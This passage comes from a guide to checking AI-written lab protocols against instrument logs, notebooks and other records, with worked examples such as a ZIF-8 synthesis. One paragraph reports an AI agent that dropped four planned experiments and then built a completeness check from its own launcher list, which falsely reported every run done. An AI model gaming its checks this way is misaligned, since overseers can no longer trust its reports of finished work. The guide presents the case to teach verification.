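- For a robot, save the file with its instructions and the log of the run, including error messages and any pauses in which a person stepped in.
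- Collect notebook pages, loose notes, and photographs or videos of the work.
- Save the exact version of the protocol that the operator followed. This may be a printout with changes in pencil, and not the latest file on the shared drive.
- Save the prompts and AI drafts behind that version, with the name and version of the model.

Instrument clocks may also be wrong. If a balance is still on winter time in summer, its log will show each weighing an hour before the step it belongs to. MHRA expects regulated laboratories to synchronise their clocks. In other laboratories, a checker can compare each instrument's clock with a phone's and record the difference.

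### The ALCOA standard

Regulated laboratories use a standard called ALCOA to decide whether a record is good enough. In FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance on drug manufacturing from the US regulator, the letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate. For a mass in a lab record, they lead to the following questions:

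| Property | Question to ask about the mass |
|---|---|
| Attributable | Who weighed it, on which balance, and for which sample? |
| Legible | Can a reader tell 0.1 from 0.7, and will the writing last? |
| Contemporaneous | Did someone or something record it during the weighing? |
| Original | Is this the first record of the value or a faithful copy of it? |
| Accurate | Does it match what the balance showed, and was the balance calibrated? |

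Some people use the name ALCOA+ and add complete, consistent, enduring and available, though MHRA expects the same of a laboratory under either name.

The FDA applies these principles strictly. Staff may not record data on scrap paper and throw it away after copying the numbers into a notebook. They may not make entries through a shared login, because nobody could tell who made them. If someone aborts a measurement, the record should show it. A university laboratory need not follow these rules, but each prevents a problem that a protocol checker would otherwise face.

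A record can meet the standard for integrity and still contain a wrong value. MHRA points out that controls on data integrity do not guarantee data quality. For example, if a thermometer reads 5 °C too high, the temperatures in a well-kept log of its readings will also be 5 °C too high.

### Which records to trust most

When two records disagree, it helps to have already decided which is more reliable. The following order is a rule of thumb based on how soon after the event each record was made and how much a person's memory or expectations could have affected it.

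| Rank | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readings that an instrument saved automatically | May belong to another sample, or the instrument may be out of calibration |
| 2 | Run logs from robots and other equipment | May list the commands and not what the machine delivered |
| 3 | Photographs, videos and container labels | Show what was there, but rarely how much of it went in |
| 4 | Notes made at the bench | Have gaps and private abbreviations |
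| 5 | Notebook entries written later | The writer may have filled gaps with the planned values |
| 6 | The operator's recollection | Fades quickly, and leading questions can change it |
| 7 | Protocol versions, prompts and AI drafts | Show what someone planned, not what anyone did |

If a balance log contains a reading of 0.53 g at 10:42 and a notebook entry written a week later gives the mass as 0.50 g, the log is better evidence of the mass. The balance saved its reading while the powder was on the pan. The person who wrote the entry may have remembered the mass or copied the target from the protocol, and nothing in the entry shows which.

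The balance log alone does not show what was on the pan. MHRA gives the example of the number 3.5, which is meaningless until a reader knows that it is the mass in milligrams of sodium chloride from batch 1234, weighed by J Smith on a certain date. A brief note written at the bench, such as "catalyst, vial 3, 10:40", connects the reading to the sample.

Without such a link, a checker can easily accept a real number from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numbers from the AI-written papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced values. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a setting, not a result.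 Lab records could cause the same problem, since a busy balance might show 0.50 g several times a day.

The form of record to collect depends on the instrument. The FDA accepts the paper printout from a simple balance as the original, but for an infrared spectrometer the original is the data file, because a user can reprocess the data and a printout of part of the spectrum may leave out a contaminant's signal.

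The ranking also depends on what the checker wants to know. Balance and oven logs do not record that the powder was sticky or that the operator had to scrape it off the glass. The operator's memory may be the only source for such details, and it is then more useful than its place in the table suggests.

### When the record is thin

Suppose a protocol contains 40 statements, and the only record of the work is one notebook page and a balance log. The checker confirms ten statements, finds that two are wrong, and has no evidence either way for the other 28. Accepting those 28 because nothing contradicts them would be a mistake, but deleting them would be just as bad, because some probably describe steps that the operator carried out and that the procedure needs.

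Work by Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggests that statements a check fails to confirm are often sound. They wrote a program that traces a number in a paper to a result file by comparing the words around the number with the labels in the file. The program then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers, and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them. Human checkers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the program accepted, but they could also trace 57% of the numbers it had not accepted in one sample and 72% in another. When the checkers found no source either, the team still did not call the number invented, because the AI agent might have calculated it without saving the result.

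A gap in an automatic log is stronger evidence that a step didn't happen than a gap in a notebook. If an oven logs every run and has no entry for the night in question, the drying step probably did not happen in that oven. But a hurried operator may well have stirred a mixture without writing it down.

A checker can sometimes fill a gap from indirect evidence. Equipment bookings show who reserved the centrifuge and when, and stock records show whether anyone opened a new bottle of solvent. A retained sample is better evidence, since a spectrum will show whether it still contains ethanol. If nothing can confirm a critical statement, the lab may have to repeat that step. Other statements that can't be confirmed should stay in the protocol, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

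### When an AI tool wrote the notebook entry

An electronic lab notebook (ELN) is software for recording laboratory work, usually with time stamps and a history of edits. Some ELNs now include AI tools that write entries. In *4 ways scientists are automating lab documentation with AI*, written for Benchling, Oyedeji-Olaniyan describes the company's tool, which can draft an entry from photographs, data files or a previous experiment. In one example, a scientist repeats last month's assay with 34 samples instead of 24, and the tool drafts the new entry from the old one. The scientist reviews the draft and decides what to save.

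Drafting a new notebook entry from a copy of an old one saves typing, but it can weaken the evidence. Suppose the old entry gives an incubation time of two hours, but this time the samples were incubated for three. Unless someone corrects the draft, the new entry will also give two hours. If an LLM later writes a protocol from that entry, the two will match only because one came from the other, and both will be wrong.

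Lee and colleagues found a computational version of this problem. The AI agent Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check for completeness, using the launcher's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent continued to rely on it in later reviews.

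To avoid checking the AI tool's text against itself, a checker needs evidence that did not pass through the tool. The electronic lab notebook's edit history may show what the entry contained before the tool changed it. If someone generated the text elsewhere and pasted it in, the history starts with the AI's version, so the checker needs the notes or files that went into the prompt.

The next step is to identify which of the described actions would have left a physical trace and look for those traces in the raw instrument data. The data must come directly from the instrument, because the tool that wrote the entry may also have generated any tables in it.

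| Statement in both the protocol and the entry | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 g of powder | The balance's own log for that morning |
| Washed three times by centrifuge | Three runs in the centrifuge's memory |
| Dried at 60 °C for 12 hours | The oven's temperature log |
| No ethanol left in the product | A new spectrum of the retained sample |
| Acid added drop by drop | Usually none, unless someone filmed it |

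Time stamps are useful even when they come from unrelated instruments. If the last centrifuge run ended at 14:00 and someone weighed the dry product at 17:00 the same day, a protocol that says it was dried for 12 hours is wrong. If no independent record exists, the checker should count the protocol and the notebook entry as a single source.

The regulators' guidance predates the general use of LLMs, but MHRA's rules for scribes are a helpful comparison. A second person may record the work when the operator cannot, for example when writing would compromise a sterile product. The scribe must write while the work is happening, the record must name both people, and the operator should sign it wherever possible. An AI tool that tidies notes in the evening fails the first condition because it did not observe the work. Naming the tool and having the operator sign the entry are still worthwhile,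 provided the operator checks the entry against the original notes first.

### Transcribing handwritten notes

LLMs can also turn handwritten pages into searchable text. *Democratizing AI‐Enhanced Experimental Optimization* (Dahlen and Forbes, 2026) describes a workflow for improving chemical reactions in which an LLM transcribes handwritten notes, a second tool gathers the observations, and an LLM uses them to write a report that suggests further experiments. A person then reviews the report for accuracy, relevance and chemical safety.

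A misread digit in the first step could affect everything after it, and in the report it looks as certain as any other typed number. It is best caught by checking the transcript against the handwritten page. Misreadings are likely with decimal points, 1 and 7, µ and m, crossed-out values, and arrows that move a note to another step. An LLM may also replace an unusual value with a more common one. If the operator incubated a plate at 32 °C and the transcript gives 37 °C, the transcription has removed a detail that the check is supposed to find.

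Checking a few numbers at random is less effective than it sounds. If a fraction p of the transcribed numbers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n numbers contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 2% of the numbers in a transcription are wrong, a random sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including an error, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 150. Random checks can show that a transcription is poor overall, but they are unreliable for finding one wrong temperature. It is better to check every quantity, temperature, time and concentration that the protocol depends on, and to sample only the rest.

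The person checking should type in each value from the page before looking at the transcript, because it is easy to read an unclear mark as a 7 when the screen already shows one. They should then find each line of the transcript on the page, which will expose anything the LLM added. Asking the LLM to mark illegible words instead of guessing may help, but it will not mark a word that it has misread with confidence. The original pages have to stay in the record because they are the only way to settle a later dispute.

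### Recording which choices AI shaped

These records document what happened, but they may not show why the protocol has a particular value. The decision record that Trattner proposed in *PLOS Biology* on 3 December 2026 would give the reason. Trattner wrote about how AI helps researchers decide what to study, but the same idea applies to much smaller choices in a protocol, such as a drying temperature.

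Several groups have worked out what such a record could contain. The template in the University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research* has fields for the model and its version, the prompt, the part of the output the researcher used, how they checked it, and whether they accepted, modified or rejected it. Researchers need to fill it in only when the tool affects the content of the research, not for every spelling suggestion. The UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a protocol, tested in five projects at Berkeley, that also records whether the human or the AI proposed an approach, and whether the human had asked for it.

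For a single choice in a laboratory protocol, the record might look like this:

- Choice: how to dry the product
- Proposed by: the LLM, without being asked, as 60 °C under vacuum for 12 hours
- Decision: the operator changed the temperature to 40 °C
- Reason: an earlier batch had softened at 55 °C
- Evidence of what happened: oven log for that night

If a later write-up gives 60 °C, a checker can see from the record that the LLM originally suggested that temperature and the operator rejected it. Without the record, the checker might find the discrepancy in the oven log but would not know whether the operator changed the temperature on purpose.

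If an AI tool writes a decision record, the record can be circular in the same way as a notebook entry. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-assisted research, partly addresses this problem with software that keeps the researcher's instructions in their own words, alongside what the AI agent did and which checks it ran. The software never infers that someone has accepted the work. A named person must declare it accepted or authorise someone or something else to do so, and work that only a model has reviewed keeps a separate label. The software cannot measure how carefully the person checked the work before accepting it.

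## Checks that need no lab work: quantities, order, materials and hazards

If a protocol's own numbers disagree, it cannot fully match any lab record, so it makes sense to check it for internal consistency before comparing it with what was done in the lab. A checker can do this with a spreadsheet, even for a draft that nobody has run. The checks start with the materials, then cover volumes and the order of the steps, because each uses the results of the one before. The hazard review comes last because it needs the corrected quantities.

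### Materials, units and equivalents

The reviewer first lists every material in the steps, including water, gases and any solution the operator prepares. For each one, the reviewer notes where the protocol introduces it and its amount, concentration and exact form. The form is the easiest of these to overlook. Copper sulfate, for example, comes as a white anhydrous powder or as blue crystals that contain water. Ten millimoles weigh 1.60 g as the powder and 2.50 g as the crystals, so someone who weighs out 1.60 g of the crystals adds only 6.4 mmol.

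*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives "add the reagent and heat gently" as an example of an instruction that leaves out necessary details, including the identity of the reagent, the quantity, the unit, the order of addition and the safe limits. It argues that someone who knows the field must decide how to fill such gaps, and that better language processing won't help. A checker who finds a gap should therefore mark it and ask, even if a sensible value comes to mind.

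The next job is to recalculate the amounts. For a solid, the number of moles is n = m / M, where m is the mass and M is the molar mass. For a liquid, the mass is the volume times the density. Dividing n by the moles of the main starting material gives the equivalents. Here is a made-up draft for turning benzyl alcohol into benzyl acetate:

| Material | Amount in the draft | Moles and equivalents in the draft | Recalculated from the amount |
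|---|---|---|---|
| Benzyl alcohol | 1.08 g | 10 mmol, 1.0 | 10.0 mmol, 1.0 |
| Acetic anhydride | 1.13 mL | 12 mmol, 1.2 | 12.0 mmol, 1.2 |
| Triethylamine | 1.52 mL | 15 mmol, 1.5 | 10.9 mmol, 1.1 |

Fifteen millimoles of triethylamine weigh 1.52 g and take up 2.09 mL, because triethylamine is less dense than water. The draft has the right number but the wrong unit, mL instead of g. The table doesn't show whether the operator should add 1.52 mL or 15 mmol, so the checker has to ask whoever wrote the draft or look in the lab record. Differences of a per cent or two usually come from rounding.

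Unit errors can also occur when a number moves between two systems of measurement. *Labwright*, an open-source tool for designing cell-culture experiments, recalculates the values in a protocol from the protocol's own inputs. In one of its illustrative examples, liquid flows over cells in a narrow channel, and the protocol gives the shear stress, or drag, on the cells as 0.5 pascals. The flow rate and channel dimensions give 0.05. The protocol's number would be correct in an older unit, dynes per square centimetre, so someone has changed the label without converting the value. Centrifuge speeds in revolutions per minute cause a similar problem, because the same speed produces different forces in rotors of different sizes.

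### Volumes, spare and vessels

Suppose a draft calls for 20 µL of a reaction mix in each well of a 96-well plate, with 10% spare to cover losses in tips and tubes. The volume to prepare is

V = N × v × (1 + s)

where N is the number of wells, v is the volume per well and s is the spare fraction. This gives 96 × 20 × 1.10 = 2,112 µL, or 2.112 mL. If the draft tells the operator to prepare 1.8 mL, the mix runs out after 90 wells, even if no liquid is lost on the way. Someone who fills the plate column by column will be left with six empty wells in the last column. If that column holds the controls, the other 90 wells may be worthless too.

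The corrected volume does not fit in a 2 mL tube. It is enough for 105.6 reactions, so a kit for 100 reactions is too small. Every ingredient has to be scaled by the same factor, because a mix with buffer for 105.6 reactions and enzyme for 96 would contain about 9% too little enzyme.

Each vessel needs to be large enough for the greatest volume it will hold, which in chemistry often comes after the reaction. A 100 mL flask can comfortably hold 60 mL of reaction mixture, but not another 100 mL of bicarbonate solution to neutralise the acid, and the foam this produces needs still more room.

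### Following the material from step to step

The order of the steps is easier to check in a table that lists what each step needs and what it produces. The draft below, also made up, describes how to purify a protein on a column. Its materials list contains buffers A, B and C.

| Step in the draft | What it needs | What it produces | Where that goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break open the cells in buffer A | Cells, buffer A | Lysate | Step 2 |
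| 2. Spin the lysate | Lysate | Clear liquid, debris | Liquid to step 3, debris not stated |
| 3. Load the liquid onto the column | Clear liquid, a column already rinsed with buffer A | Column holding the protein, run-through | Column to step 4, run-through not stated |
| 4. Release the protein with buffer C | Loaded column, buffer C | Purified protein | Not stated |

Step 3 needs a rinsed column, but no earlier step rinses it. Buffer B is in the materials list but no step uses it, which suggests that the draft is missing a wash between steps 3 and 4. The draft also has no instructions for storing the product or for keeping the flow-through, which would contain the protein if it failed to bind.

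A table like this reveals a missing step only if something else in the text depends on that step or goes unused without it. If the draft had also left buffer B out of the materials list, only someone who knew the method would have noticed that the wash was missing.

*LabCompiler* does much the same thing in software. An LLM first converts the protocol into a graph that records each operation's materials, quantities and conditions, and shows which operations depend on which. Fixed rules then break the operations down into 26 standard kinds of action. For example, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers, one per well. A program can then count the transfers and add up their volumes.

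The graph helps with two kinds of error that *LabCompiler*'s developers planted in their test protocols. One is a missing step that a later step relies on, such as stopping a labelling reaction before washing the cells. The other is a contradiction between distant steps, such as using reagents for a different number of samples than were prepared earlier. Each sentence in such a protocol can look fine by itself. The software is designed to leave the decision to a person when the evidence does not settle how to fix a problem.

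### Schemas that reject incomplete designs

A lab can avoid some of this checking by having the model fill in a form. Smith and colleagues required each of GPT-5's plate designs to follow a schema, a fixed description of what a valid design contains. A program checked the plate layout, the controls and the number of repeats, and confirmed that every reagent was available and every volume was permitted. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote the procedures that ran the robots, so the model had far fewer opportunities to make errors.

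The schema did not initially catch every arithmetic error. Each 20 µL reaction had 5 µL of cell extract, 2 µL of DNA, 2 µL of a basic buffer and 11 µL for everything else. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required buffer volume to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded 20 µL. The team then added a rule to prevent this.

A rule requiring a minimum amount of each essential ingredient would probably have stopped the other flawed plate, which contained only glucose and ribose. Both cases show that a schema catches only the errors someone has written a rule for. The low count of flawed plates also includes only designs that had passed the schema, so it is not GPT-5's error rate before checking.

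### Formal languages for procedures

A schema suits experiments that all have the same structure. For more varied work, chemists have developed formal languages in which a procedure is a list of defined actions, each with its own required details. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (2023) introduced CLAIRify, an early system that used an LLM to translate ordinary text into one such language, the chemical description language XDL. A verifier checked the output against the language's rules and sent any errors back to the LLM for another attempt. A procedure that passed was valid XDL, but it could still have the wrong temperature or lack a step.

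Expert chemists often preferred CLAIRify's translations to those of an older program that used fixed rules. *A framework for reviewing the results of automated conversion* (Machi, Akiyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chemists considered a missing action more serious than an ambiguous or wrong one. This makes sense because a missing action leaves no odd instruction for a reader to question. When a draft has a source, it is therefore best to check that the draft includes every action in the source before checking any values.

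Machi and colleagues built an interface for this kind of review. It highlights the actions and quantities in the original text and shows two translations beside it, one from CLAIRify and one from a rule-based program. In a test on six procedures, the two translations together contained more of the correct actions than either alone. The comparison covered only the synthesis, because purification and analysis involve too many different operations and depend on the equipment. A reviewer therefore still has to check most of the post-treatment by hand.

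### Rules for particular assays, and layout solvers

A valid procedure can still break a rule that every specialist knows. *AEGIS* contains 22 such rules for common assays, for example that the operator must mix after each dilution and dispense protein standards from the lowest concentration to the highest. Its developers tested it on 24 robot protocols, 13 of which had a planted error. Two of the 11 supposedly correct protocols, which came from the robot manufacturer's tutorials, mistakenly had the robot reuse a pipette tip.

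A program that searched the code for forbidden patterns missed five of the 15 faulty protocols. Four of those errors could be found only by tracing how the code would run, such as a loop that kept the same tip by default. An LLM given both the code and the rules found all 15, with one to three false alarms depending on the model. But every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test does not show how well *AEGIS* finds errors that its rules do not cover.

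Layouts are better suited to a constraint solver, a program that searches for an arrangement that meets every condition on a list. On a robot's deck, the conditions might be that each position holds one item, that the tips fit the pipette and that two particular reagents are not next to each other. On a plate, they might keep the controls away from the edges, where liquid evaporates faster. If the conditions conflict, the solver reports that no layout exists, while an LLM might ignore one of them without reporting it. The solver still needs a correct list of items. If an LLM compiles that list and leaves out a tube, the layout will omit the tube even though it meets every condition.

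### Simulated runs

Some errors involve the movement of objects and are hard to spot by reading a protocol. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which every protocol must run in a virtual copy of the laboratory before it runs in the real one. The copy includes a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and a thermocycler, which heats and cools samples to copy DNA. If the arm hits something, cannot reach a position or finds a plate missing, the simulation stops. The LLM then receives a description of the problem and revises the protocol.

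The team asked six LLMs to convert the same DNA-copying procedure into robot commands. Five left out the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting a plate, which could have damaged the equipment. GPT-5 made no errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two simulated runs because they corrected every instance of the mistake after the simulation found one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed three because they corrected one instance at a time.

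The smallest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also passed after three runs, but its protocol never removed the seal from the plate before the fluorescence reading. The simulation did not check for a seal. A researcher noticed the omission and told the model, which then added the step.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such errors by rereading its own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan with two plates and switched off the simulation. The model found that both plates would end up in the plate reader and moved one, but this blocked a position the other needed. It fixed that too and reported that the protocol was ready. The protocol still put plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way round. The test covered only one plan and one model from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a simulation would detect them whichever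 model wrote the protocol.

One of the generated protocols then ran on the real equipment. The wells with DNA gave a strong signal, the controls stayed at the background level, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got by hand. The simulation could not have predicted these results, because it does not model liquids, chemical reactions or living cells. A person therefore reviews the science after each protocol passes the simulation, partly to check that the model hasn't damaged the experiment while fixing the movements.

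The team also had the models convert a longer procedure for staining cells, and every model's version passed the first time. The models interpreted "room temperature" differently, though, with values from 22 to 25 °C. The difference may not matter for this stain, but a checker should replace such phrases with a range the lab has agreed on.

### Hazard review before the first run

None of these checks shows that a procedure is safe. A qualified person should review the hazards before anyone runs an AI-written protocol for the first time, and again after any change to the materials, conditions or scale. The list of materials and the table of steps provide most of what the reviewer needs:

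- For each material, read the safety data sheet for the exact form and concentration in the protocol.
- For each step, ask what heat, gas or pressure it could produce, and what would happen if the stirring stopped or someone added a reagent too quickly.
- Look at what meets in the waste bottle as well as in the flask. Acidic waste releases chlorine if it goes into a bottle that contains bleach.
- Check that the protocol names the protective equipment, the ventilation and any approvals that the work requires.

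Scale needs particular attention because checking the equivalents won't reveal the hazard. If a chemist makes a reaction ten times larger, the equivalents stay the same. The reaction releases ten times as much heat, but a flask of the same shape with ten times the volume has only about 4.6 times the surface through which to lose it. The larger mixture may therefore boil even if the smaller one stayed cool.

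Software can enforce limits that a lab has already chosen. *Labwright*, for instance, rejects a dose of the toxic cancer drug doxorubicin above 0.5 mM. Getting a model to recognise a hazard that nobody has listed is much harder. Hsu and colleagues cite benchmark results in which leading models missed critical hazards in more than 30% of realistic laboratory scenarios. The benchmark dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

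Good answers to written questions are also weak evidence that a model will detect hazards on a real bench. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark that tests models from the point of view of the person or robot doing the work, points out that laboratory hazards are often hard to see, as with transparent glassware, and that the harm is usually irreversible. Models' multiple-choice safety scores poorly predicted how they handled the benchmark's laboratory scenes. A reviewer can therefore use an LLM to add hazards to a list, but should not remove one because the LLM labels it harmless.

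### Consistent numbers, wrong target

A protocol can pass all these checks and still aim for the wrong value. In *Labwright*, an LLM proposes inputs such as channel size and flow rate, and ordinary code calculates everything that follows from them. When the request stated the target value, 88% to 100% of the designs were usable. When the model had to recall the target itself, the figure fell to 40% for one model and 47% for another, because correct calculations can't make up for a wrong target. These last two percentages are rough, since there were only 15 requests of this kind.

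In two examples from the tool's documentation, users request a liver model with the shear stress found in sinusoids, the liver's smallest blood vessels. One design has a flow rate of 2 µL per minute and a shear stress of 0.05 pascals. The other has 40 µL per minute and 1 pascal. The calculations are correct in both, and both values fall within the tool's plausible range. But the shear stresses differ by a factor of 20, so at least one is a poor match for the liver. A reader who recalculates the numbers still can't tell which one to use, whether anyone ever ran a chip at that flow rate, or whether the cells survived.

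## Comparing the procedure with the record line by line

Only the lab record can show whether anyone ran a procedure as written. Reconciliation means comparing each statement in the protocol with that record and settling every difference. It is slow, and most of the effort goes into lines that turn out to be right. The work goes best when the checker first splits the protocol into separate claims, then decides how close a match has to be, looks for each claim in the record, and finally searches the record for work the protocol leaves out.

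Take an invented example. A chemist makes ZIF-8, a porous crystalline material in which 2-methylimidazole, a small organic molecule, links zinc atoms into a framework. An LLM later writes up the work as follows:

> Dissolve zinc nitrate (0.595 g, 3.14 mmol) in methanol (40 mL). Dissolve 2-methylimidazole (1.314 g, 16.0 mmol) in methanol (40 mL). Combine the solutions and stir at room temperature for 24 h. Collect the white solid by centrifugation, then wash and dry. Yield: 0.230 g (32%).

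The draft's numbers are consistent when checked on paper. Anhydrous zinc nitrate has a molar mass of 189.4 g/mol, so 0.595 g is 3.14 mmol, and the percentage yield is calculated from that amount. A careful reader would still ask how to wash and dry the solid.

### Splitting the text into claims

A claim is the smallest statement that a checker can compare with the record separately. It may concern an action, a material, an amount, a condition, a duration or an observation. "Combine the solutions and stir at room temperature for 24 h" contains four claims: the chemist combined the solutions, stirred the mixture, kept it at room temperature and continued for 24 hours. A checker who treats the sentence as one item may find a note about stirring and mark the whole sentence as confirmed, even if the record doesn't show the 24 hours.

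Amounts often need to be split into separate claims too. The University of York guidance recommends giving several quantities for each reagent, with the measured quantity first, as in "benzoic acid (0.61 g, 5 mmol, 1.0 equiv.)". Only the mass comes from the balance, and the other numbers are calculated, so they can be wrong even when the mass is right. In the ZIF-8 draft, the mass of zinc nitrate and the number of moles are separate claims.

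Some claims are only implied. "Collect the white solid" implies that the product is in the solid, not the liquid. A procedure that doesn't mention an atmosphere implies that the reaction ran in air. These claims belong on the list if they could affect the result.

A list of claims can also lose details it has no place for. Rühle's *Natural Language Processing for Automated Workflow and Knowledge Graph Generation* describes training LLMs to turn written procedures into lists of actions for automated laboratories. The prompts included examples Rühle had annotated by hand. In one, the original procedure calls for a flame-dried flask and a nitrogen atmosphere, which keep out water that would react with one of the ingredients. The action list includes the chemicals, amounts and temperatures, but neither precaution. In another, the mixture is "stirred at 100 °C" for three hours, but the action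 list includes only heating and waiting, not stirring. These lists were good enough for their purpose, but a checker needs separate columns for conditions such as atmosphere, dryness and stirring.

An LLM can do the splitting, but it may add claims as well as lose them. A small model in Rühle's project sometimes invented a whole procedure and added it to the end of its output. Rules for tidying the output can also add claims. *Automated LLM based Extraction of Standardized Synthesis Procedures* (Costa, Manica and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to clean up action lists from LLMs. For organic procedures, one rule inserts room temperature if the text mentions cooling but gives no temperature, and another selects the liquid if the text doesn't specify what to keep after filtration. The equivalent filtration rule for single-atom catalysts selects the solid.

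These are sensible guesses, and the full set of rules brought the action lists of all seven models closer to the reference lists. For the best model, the similarity rose from 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But a checker who works from the tidied list may look for evidence of a temperature that the protocol never gave, or may tick it off because the room was at room temperature. It is safer to copy the protocol's exact words beside each claim and to compare the finished list with the protocol before opening the record.

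### Setting tolerances first

The checker should write down the tolerances before seeing any differences, because afterwards it is tempting to accept a difference just to avoid more work.

A single percentage for everything does not work. If someone uses 5% more solvent to rinse a filter, it probably makes no difference, but an incubator that is 5% too warm is at almost 39 °C instead of 37 °C, which may harm the cells inside. For the ZIF-8 synthesis, a checker might choose the following tolerances:

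| Claim | Tolerance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and form of each chemical | None | A different hydrate contains a different proportion of zinc |
| Each mass | ±0.005 g | This is under 1% of the smaller mass |
| Moles of 2-methylimidazole per mole of zinc | 7.6 to 8.4 | The ratio affects the size of the crystals |
| Stirring time | ±10 minutes | The crystals may continue to change while the mixture stirs |
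| Number of washes | None | Each wash removes more of the unreacted material |
| Temperature during heating under vacuum | ±5 °C | The oven is no more accurate than this |

The ratio has its own tolerance because small errors can add up. If one mass is 1% too high and the other is 1% too low, the ratio changes by about 2%.

The precision of a number also matters. The University of York advises chemists to give values with the precision they used in the laboratory. If a protocol gives 1.4 mL and the record gives 1.42 mL, the two agree, because 1.42 rounds to 1.4. But the same record contradicts a protocol that gives 1.400 mL, which implies a measurement to the nearest 0.001 mL. LLMs can easily add or drop a trailing zero when they reformat a table, so when a number is unusually precise, it's worth checking whether the instrument that supposedly produced it can measure that finely.

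US drug manufacturers must set some limits in advance. *Master production and control records*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out what the approved procedure for a drug must contain. It allows reasonable variations in the amount of an ingredient only if the approved procedure justifies them. The procedure must also state the highest and lowest acceptable yields, as percentages of the theoretical yield, and the manufacturer must investigate any batch outside those limits.

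Yield limits are useful in research as well, because a strange yield can reveal a problem in a step that nobody recorded. One mole of zinc gives at most one mole of ZIF-8, which has a molar mass of 227.6 g/mol without solvent. The theoretical yield from 2.00 mmol of zinc is therefore

2.00 mmol × 227.6 g/mol = 455 mg, or 0.455 g

If the product of such a run weighs 0.50 g, it must contain something other than ZIF-8, most likely methanol.

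### Looking for each claim in the record

The checker now takes the claims one at a time and gives each of them one of four marks:

- **Confirmed:** a suitable record agrees with the claim within the tolerance.
- **Contradicted:** a record gives something different.
- **Unsupported:** the records that ought to show it exist but contain no trace of it, and no cited source supports it.
- **Not recorded:** the lab kept no record that could settle the matter.

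The last two are easy to confuse, but they call for different action. Suppose the ZIF-8 draft also included a step to filter the zinc solution before use. If the notebook lists all the equipment for the run and doesn't include a filter, the step is unsupported and should come out of the protocol unless the operator can account for it. Many chemists never write down stirring speed, though, so a speed that appears only in the draft would count as not recorded and stay in the text, marked as unconfirmed.

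Each mark needs a reference that lets a second person find the evidence, such as "Balance log, 14 May, 09:48" rather than just "notebook". The entry must also belong to the run being checked.

Here is the comparison for the invented ZIF-8 synthesis:

| Claim in the draft | Lab record | Mark | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc nitrate, 0.595 g | Balance log, 09:48: 0.595 g | Confirmed | No change to the mass |
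| 3.14 mmol of zinc nitrate | Photograph of the label: zinc nitrate hexahydrate, so 2.00 mmol | Contradicted | Zinc nitrate hexahydrate, 2.00 mmol |
| 2-Methylimidazole, 1.314 g, 16.0 mmol | Balance log, 09:55: 1.314 g | Confirmed | No change |
| Methanol, 40 mL for each solution | Notebook: "2 × 40 mL MeOH" | Confirmed | No change |
| Room temperature | No entry | Not recorded | Room temperature (not measured) |
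| Stir for 24 h | Notebook: "stirred 1 h"; centrifuge started at 11:20 | Contradicted | Stir for 1 h |
| Collect a white solid by centrifugation | Photograph of the tube; centrifuge memory | Confirmed | No change |
| Wash | Notebook: "washed MeOH × 3" | Confirmed | Wash three times with methanol |
| Dry | Notebook: "dried" | Confirmed | No change so far |
| Yield of 0.230 g | Balance log, next day, 09:05: 0.230 g | Confirmed | No change |
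| Yield of 32% | 0.230 g is 51% of 0.455 g | Contradicted | 51% |

The missing word "hexahydrate" caused two of the three contradictions. The hexahydrate has a molar mass of 297.5 g/mol, so 0.595 g contains 2.00 mmol of zinc, and the mixture has eight molecules of 2-methylimidazole per zinc atom. The calculation in the draft uses the molar mass of the anhydrous salt, which gives 3.14 mmol of zinc and about 5.1 molecules per zinc atom. This error also raises the theoretical yield from 0.455 g to 0.715 g, which lowers the percentage yield from 51% to 32%.

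Whether this error would affect the next experiment depends on whether the chemist follows the mass or the number of millimoles. A chemist who weighs out 0.595 g from the usual bottle, which contains the hexahydrate, gets the right mixture by accident. Another who wants 3.14 mmol and calculates the mass from the label weighs out 0.935 g, makes a mixture with a ratio of 5.1, and would disagree with the first about whether the protocol works.

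The times also rule out the 24 hours of stirring, even without the notebook. The chemist weighed the 2-methylimidazole at 09:55 and started the centrifuge at 11:20 the same day, so the mixture cannot have stirred for more than 85 minutes.

### Reading the record in the other direction

Seven of the 11 rows in the table are confirmed, including "dry", but the draft lacks the treatment that makes the product usable. A checker who starts from the draft can only look for what it mentions, and a word as vague as "dry" will match almost anything in the lab record.

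Standardizing action names can remove differences that a line-by-line comparison should catch. When Rühle's model used too many different names, the clean-up replaced freeze-drying, air-drying and drying in a desiccator with a single action, DRY. It also replaced SUSPEND with DISSOLVE, although a suspended solid has not dissolved. Comparing two such lists would not distinguish a freeze-dried powder from an air-dried one.

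To find steps missing from the protocol, the checker goes through the record from beginning to end, crosses out each entry that the protocol already describes, and examines what remains. It helps to start with entries from before the protocol's first step, because someone may have dried a solvent or prepared a solution days earlier. The search should continue up to the measurement that produced the reported result.

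In the ZIF-8 example, three entries remain:

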